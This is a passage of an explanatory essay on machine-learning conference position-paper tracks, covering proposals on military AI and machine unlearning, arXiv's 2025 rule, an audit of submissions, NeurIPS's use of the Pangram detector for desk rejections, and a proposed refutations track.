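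Cummings accepts part of the usual objection that a ban would slow innovation, since AI systems cannot mature without exposure to real conditions. The test ranges would provide that exposure, and a national research program would study hallucinations. But Cummings does not specify how well developers must predict hallucinations before the ban ends, so a government could keep it indefinitely or lift it at any time.

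Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would regulate a wider range of weapons and prohibit fewer uses. Their rules apply if a weapon meets two conditions:

1. It cannot function without machine learning, and the learning brings risks such as misidentified targets or failure in unfamiliar surroundings.
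2. The learning contributes to targeting or the use of force, even if it only advises a human.

These conditions exclude naval mines and older radar-seeking weapons but cover software that recommends targets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute likewise considers the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to soldiers. For other weapons, they propose that a voluntary group of countries agree on tests, such as whether a system trained in forests still recognizes vehicles in a desert. Each government would test its own weapons and could keep sensitive details secret, which makes joining easier but gives rivals little reason to trust the results. To protect civilian research, they also ask for international rules on when a data center, a model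 or a researcher becomes a lawful military target, and want universities to disclose military funding.

The two approaches differ most over ordinary weapons. Cummings's ban would not cover a drone that picks out tanks with a conventional image-recognition network, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require it to pass tests. Cummings would outlaw a missile guided partly by a language model, while the other proposal would allow it into service if it passed. Cummings and Simmons-Edler's group both call for much better testing and doubt that a human in the loop is enough protection. In a later study described by Defense One (2026), people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which supports that doubt.

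Governments had made little progress toward shared limits by late 2026. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a blueprint for military AI in 2024, but only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the next agreement, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### Removing information and hiding it

Privacy law drove much of the early interest in machine unlearning. The EU's data protection regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data, so researchers looked for ways to remove one person's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They now also use the term for attempts to stop a generative model from producing certain material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people confuse these two goals and that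 achieving one does not achieve the other.

The surest way to remove data is to delete them from the training set and train a new model, which is often too expensive. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, use a formal definition of what a cheaper method should achieve. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set B of possible models,

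P(unlearned model is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in B) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning gives exactly the same range of results as training without the data. Larger values allow bigger differences. Nobody can feasibly check this for a very large model, so researchers usually look at its outputs instead.

A company might suppress information by training the model further to avoid a subject, or by adding a filter that blocks certain answers. The information remains in the model, where it can still influence other outputs, and a clever prompt may bring it out.

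Removal has the opposite weakness, as the image generator CommonCanvas illustrates. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the training data did include people's own photographs of the character, and the model can still draw a recognizable Mickey. A filter could block such drawings, but it would need information about what Mickey looks like.

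The difference matters in privacy law because a person may object to a model containing their data or to what the model reveals about them. If a law requires a company to remove someone's data from a model, a filter probably won't comply. Removal may not help with what the model reveals, since it can infer someone's health from data about similar people and a few details in the prompt. In a related case in 2019, the EU's top court accepted suppression, ruling that Google had to hide certain search results from users in member countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

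The test in US copyright law is whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and no formula can decide that. The law also allows some parodies, which a filter may not recognize. Bogen and colleagues warn that if a company retrains its model without an artist's work and gets a similar picture, this does not prove that it never copied the artist, because other copies of the work may remain in the data. A different picture would also prove little, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models.

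Marino and colleagues are more hopeful about unlearning. They find six ways it could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but each faces a serious obstacle.

| Purpose | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Improve accuracy | Companies struggle to find the bad data that cause errors |
| Reduce bias | Unlearning cannot supply data that were missing |
| Prevent leaks of confidential data | Forgetting some data can expose other data |
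| Undo data poisoning by attackers | Most current methods fail |
| Prevent dangerous outputs | A model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless data |
| Respect copyright | If the owner had opted out, the violation happened during training |

They ask researchers to work on these obstacles and lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the methods will improve much soon. They want judges and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, without expecting perfect results.

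A law that endorsed unlearning would be risky unless it specified the goal. Marino and colleagues count any method that changes a model's parameters as unlearning, but exclude filters. Such methods include further training, much of which Bogen and colleagues class as suppression. A company could therefore train its model to avoid talking about someone and report that it had unlearned the person's data. The first use in the table is probably the best, because a company can measure whether accuracy improved without having to prove that the old data left no trace.

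### Addictive content, robots and pay for data

Khraishi and colleagues (2025) discuss addictive personalized content. Social media companies already choose posts to hold each user's attention, and with generative AI they could make new material for a single person. Any rule against addictive content would have to distinguish compulsive use from enjoyment, which is hard to do from viewing time alone.

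*Embodied AI* (Perlo et al., 2025) argues that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not cover all the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world. It recommends mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on liability for harm. A robot, like a weapon, may pass its tests in one setting and fail in another.

Vincent and colleagues (2025) want journalists, artists and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies. One writer has little leverage, because a model trained without that writer's work would be almost as good, but a large group could withhold enough work to make the model noticeably worse. Competition law may prevent this, since it often forbids independent sellers from setting prices together.

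### Uptake outside the track

No lawmaker, company or conference appears to have adopted any of these proposals, although some events resemble them. After Bommasani wrote the paper, the United Nations formed a scientific panel on AI, inspired partly by the IPCC. Bommasani considered the panel's function unclear and its future uncertain because of remarks by President Trump. If the panel succeeds, NeurIPS will have less reason to take on that role. The changes NeurIPS announced for the 2026 position track include none of Bommasani's three trials.

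Members of the US Congress have drafted limits on military AI, including a framework from Elissa Slotkin, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Anthropic has also insisted on limiting the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wants to use software for any lawful purpose. In September, TNW (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Nothing links the limits from Congress or Anthropic to the papers by Cummings or by Simmons-Edler and colleagues. The US commitment to keep a human involved in any nuclear launch dates from 2022, three years before the track opened.

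## Do position papers belong at a machine-learning conference?

The track's proposals have had little uptake, so it is reasonable to ask why a conference for technical research should spend its reviewers' time on them. Supporters can point to arguments that changed the field. Yang and colleagues' list of influential works includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei and colleagues described five kinds of safety problem and suggested experiments on each. Much later research on alignment followed that outline. The list also includes "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Richard Sutton's short essay on what has driven progress in AI. But arguments can evidently redirect a field without a conference track, since Amodei and colleagues posted their paper online and Sutton's essay appeared on a personal website.

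Before the tracks existed, a position paper had to pass review as research to appear in the proceedings. Kiri Wagstaff, who later chaired ICML's first position track, managed this in 2012 with "Machine Learning that Matters". Wagstaff complained that researchers chased better scores on standard datasets without asking whether anyone outside the field benefited. The paper also included a tally of how papers at the previous year's ICML had tested their methods, which gave reviewers something to check. An equally good argument without such data would probably have been harder to get accepted.

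Review should also improve the arguments. ICML requires authors to answer a credible opposing view and asks for positions that are "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". Bloggers don't have to meet these requirements. But there is little evidence on how much review improves the papers, and reviewers miss errors. For example, the NeurIPS paper on small "analog" models contains a cost estimate that is probably at least five times too low.

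Much of the case against including position papers comes from people who run these tracks. Engelhardt and Gorman conceded that the criteria were unusually subjective, which matters more when reviewers don't know the subject. The track's papers discuss the laws of war, copyright and the workings of the IPCC, which few machine-learning researchers have studied. NeurIPS's 2026 call lets authors name the disciplines they draw on so that the chairs can find suitable reviewers. But the chairs now recruit reviewers from the same pool as the technical tracks, which should help a paper on Bayesian statistics more than one on nuclear command.

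Publication at a prestigious conference can also make an opinion seem more authoritative than it is. ICML's reviewers need not agree with the position papers they recommend, so acceptance only means that the argument is worth considering. A legislator who learns that NeurIPS published a proposal to ban a weapon could easily mistake it for the field's view.

Critics can also object that reviewers are already overstretched. At three reviews each, the 496 papers considered in 2025 required about 1,500 reviews, and about a third of the reviewers did not respond. But closing the position track would do little to ease the overall shortage, because the main track had more than 40 times as many papers. The lack of reviewers with suitable expertise seems a more serious objection, because recruiting more machine-learning researchers would not solve it.

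### arXiv's 2025 rule

Acceptance now also affects whether authors can post a position paper on arXiv, a free online archive. Machine-learning researchers usually post their papers there, often before any conference has reviewed them. In *Attention Authors* (October 31, 2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. The change fits arXiv's general *Policies for specific content types*, which says the archive typically does not accept opinion pieces or proposals for future research.

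A research paper that NeurIPS rejects can stay on arXiv, where people can read and cite it while its authors try another conference. A rejected position paper can't go on arXiv until another venue accepts it, which takes months, so its authors must wait or post it somewhere less visible. At the 2025 acceptance rate of 8%, arXiv's rule would keep most of the track's submissions off the archive for months or longer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared on arXiv in 2016, might not qualify today unless a conference or journal had accepted it.

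The rule is probably hardest on papers that argue only in words, because moderators may treat a paper that includes an experiment as ordinary research. The rule also gives authors a new reason to submit to the position tracks. That may have contributed to the growth in submissions in 2026, though nobody has shown that it did.

### The complaint about technical papers

The 2025 track drew a complaint that it was biased against technical topics. NeurIPS replied that some of the rejected papers were semi-technical and belonged in the main track. But the chairs accepted that their reviewers may have leaned toward certain kinds of expertise, and they gave "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" as an example of a topic they would welcome in 2026.

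The public record only weakly supports the complaint. Judging by the titles that Yang and colleagues list, at least 20 of the 55 publicly visible rejected papers (36%) are mainly technical or scientific, including one on how vision models should handle images of different sizes. About 10 of the 40 accepted papers (25%) are mainly technical or scientific. The gap could easily be due to chance, and most rejected papers are missing from the count. But some of the preference was deliberate, since the chairs rejected some excellent technical papers as too specialized.

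### An audit of 191 papers

In an August 2026 audit, Yang, Li and Liu question whether the tracks attract the kind of argument they were made for. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to sort the 191 papers by main claim. The model labeled 143 (74.9%) "reformist", meaning they propose changes to existing practice, and 33 (17.3%) "normative", meaning they propose a new direction for the field. The rest describe the field or make predictions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tracks receive plenty of useful criticism but too few papers that open new lines of work.

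The labels are fairly consistent. A person who hadn't seen them agreed with 81% of them. A second language model agreed with 85%, but it had seen the first model's answers.

The definition of "reformist" is a bigger problem. In the body of their paper, Yang and colleagues describe a reformist paper as one that argues for adjusting an existing practice, for instance by replacing a benchmark that has become too easy. But they prompted Gemini to use the label for any paper that "proposes a specific method, practice, or institutional change". Bommasani's working group at NeurIPS, Cummings's weapons ban and the law on analog models would all fit that wording. Position papers are supposed to recommend what should be done, so a high count was likely. The abstract nevertheless presents three-quarters of the papers as critiques of an existing benchmark, evaluation or methodology, although only 44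 papers (23%) had the critique of an existing benchmark or dataset as their main empirical contribution.

Gemini also labeled eight famous papers, none of them as normative. It labeled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reformist, along with the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but put more weight on whether a paper gave other researchers something to build on, such as a model, a measurement or a set of experiments. Influential papers usually did, and few of the 2025 papers did. This contrast is plausible, but they picked the influential papers by hand, already knowing which ones had become influential.

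The audit also found that papers with more empirical material did not get higher scores from reviewers. The correlation was −0.03 at NeurIPS and 0.07 at ICML, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This does not show that reviewers ignored the strength of the evidence, because the audit did not measure strength. A good reviewer would not rank papers by its scale of 0 to 5, which gives 0 to a careful argument without data, 3 to a proposal for an experiment that nobody has run, and 4 to a study that supports the thesis, whether it is done well or badly.

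The scores are also noisy, since the two language models agreed on only half of them. Random errors pull correlations toward zero, although Yang and colleagues say that noise could not have hidden a meaningful correlation. With 95 papers, the NeurIPS figure is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.23 and 0.17, even before allowing for those errors. A weak relationship is therefore possible among these papers, though a strong one is unlikely. Including the missing rejected papers could also change the correlation if they had both poor evidence and low scores.

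Only one of the 191 papers stated what observation would count against its position. Gemini generated one for every paper, so the authors presumably could have too. Yang and colleagues would require each paper to include a sentence on this, which would take little effort. The requirement would suit some positions better than others. Cummings could say that the case for a ban would weaken if developers learned to predict hallucinations, but no experiment could refute the view that machines should never decide to kill.

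The audit's explanation for this is partly mistaken. Yang and colleagues blame criteria that ask for "novelty, rigor, and significance", but that wording matches the 2026 call, and reviewers in 2025 used the older list of seven criteria. They also suggest that reviewers prefer reformist papers because these are easier to check. But normative papers at NeurIPS scored 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference too small to mean much.

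### AI-written submissions

Reviewers need hours to assess an argument that a language model can write in minutes. In 2026, NeurIPS required position-paper authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. They could still use AI in the underlying research, and had to declare how they used it. In NeurIPS's account of the policy, the chairs explained that AI-written text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, leaving reviewers to check it.

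They enforced the rule with Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 75%. The Pangram AI score is the percentage of windows flagged. A flagged window can also contain human writing, so a paper can score 100% even if AI did not write every word.

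On the first run, 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%, compared with only 2.1% of a sample from the datasets and evaluations track. The gap suggests that position papers are especially tempting to generate with AI, which counts against the format.

A long window can hide a lot of human writing, so the chairs ran the test again with windows of about 100 words. Pangram finds short passages harder to judge. With the shorter windows, none of ten papers that the chairs had generated with ChatGPT scored 100%, although all scored at least 70%. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence:

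| Pangram AI score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Desk rejection |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | 79 | Desk rejection |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Desk rejection |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Request for proof |

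The 178 desk rejections normally allowed no appeal. Some of the 79 papers in the second row presumably also scored above 90%, since 12.7% of submissions is about 123 papers. But under that row's rule, an author could lose a paper scoring 82% because of a co-author's other submission.

The best evidence for the chairs' method comes from 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They were published before ChatGPT, and Pangram scored all of them below 50%. The chairs also cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one mistake if people had written all 969 submissions unaided.

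Papers that a person drafted and a model reworked are harder cases, and there is little evidence about them. The chairs took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT 5.5 make changes ranging from proofreading and translation to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the permissible changes and flagged the clearly impermissible ones. But ten tries without a false alarm are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. Random errors at that rate would almost never push a whole paper to 80%, but errors may cluster within a paper because the same author and editing tool usually shape every page.

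The best-known complaint came from a rejected author who posted on Reddit as u/Asleep-Requirement13. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, this author ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. A detector is calibrated if about 75% of the passages it rates at 75% contain AI text, and the chairs published no such test for position papers. The scores of the chairs' papers don't show whether Pangram is calibrated either, because the chairs may have used AI where the rules allowed it. All the scores were below 80%, but some were above 50%, and errors of that size could matter for the 22 authors or teams whose declarations counted against them.

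The chairs' reasoning is also partly circular. Only the authors know how they wrote their papers, so the finding that 28.2% relied substantially on AI depends on the detector in dispute. The FAccT papers and the test passages reduce this problem, because people know where those came from. A larger set of recent papers with complete drafting histories would reduce it further. In 2025, the track rejected a paper in which Geng and Poibeau argued that detecting AI-written text "remains an unsolved problem".

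Even a perfect detector would not show that the policy is wise. On a statistics blog, Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, separates authors who let AI do their thinking from authors who have their own ideas but let AI write them up. If the detector almost never errs, the chance that a flagged paper comes from the first group is roughly

share who delegate the thinking ÷ (share who delegate the thinking + share who delegate only the writing).

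With shares of 40% and 20%, the chance that a flagged paper is bad is two-thirds. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting a bad one through, rejection makes sense only when that chance is above two-thirds, so the policy would be exactly at the threshold. If the second share were 25%, the chance would fall to 62% and a flag alone would not justify rejection. Jessica made up these numbers for illustration, and still favors detection for now because there are so many poor papers. However, the NeurIPS rule forbids both kinds of author from having AI write the paper, so Jessica's model is much more relevant to whether the rule is good than to whether the chairs applied it correctly.

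ICML handled a related problem more cautiously that year. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that reviewers who had agreed not to use language models used them to write 795 reviews. ICML avoided general AI-text detectors, and a person verified every case. ICML then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the agreement.

The 123 authors or teams that NeurIPS asked for proof had until June 15 to show that AI had added no new substance to their papers and that they had checked its work. They also had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after the AI edited it. This standard is easier to meet than the rule itself, because a heavily reworded paper could pass if the ideas were the authors' own. But people who don't keep old drafts might struggle to prove anything. NeurIPS does not appear to have published the results of the appeals. Depending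 on those results, between 668 and 791 submissions would have remained, before any other rejections or withdrawals.

### A track for refutations

Some researchers want conferences to publish critiques of earlier papers as well. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the large conferences have no regular way to correct a paper after publishing it. In 2022, for example, ICML gave an award to a paper claiming that a method of condensing data protected privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method did no better than a simple baseline and that the proof assumed something stronger than its result. Such replies often appear as preprints, blog posts or social media threads, without the authority that peer review gives the original.

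Critics in the proposed track would have to use proofs, experiments or new analysis of the data to show a serious flaw in an influential paper. The conference would link each critique to the paper it criticizes and let the original authors respond. Reviewers would reject personal attacks and quibbles. Critics could also challenge papers with reproducible results but misleading conclusions, which existing reproducibility efforts mostly don't cover.

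Main tracks already accept some refutations, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and occasionally have ties to it. The position track is not a dependable alternative. In 2025, it rejected a paper by Schaeffer and three others disputing the common claim that AI models will collapse when developers train them on AI-generated text.

Refutations can be wrong too. One team had to revise its attack on a defense against manipulated images after finding errors in its own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues would address this with strict standards and perhaps several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that conferences cannot fix ordinary peer review because reviewers have too little time and too few are qualified. Critics could spend a year on a refutation, but its reviewers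 would still have only weeks. Those reviewers would at least have a specific claim to check, which reviewers of many position papers do not.
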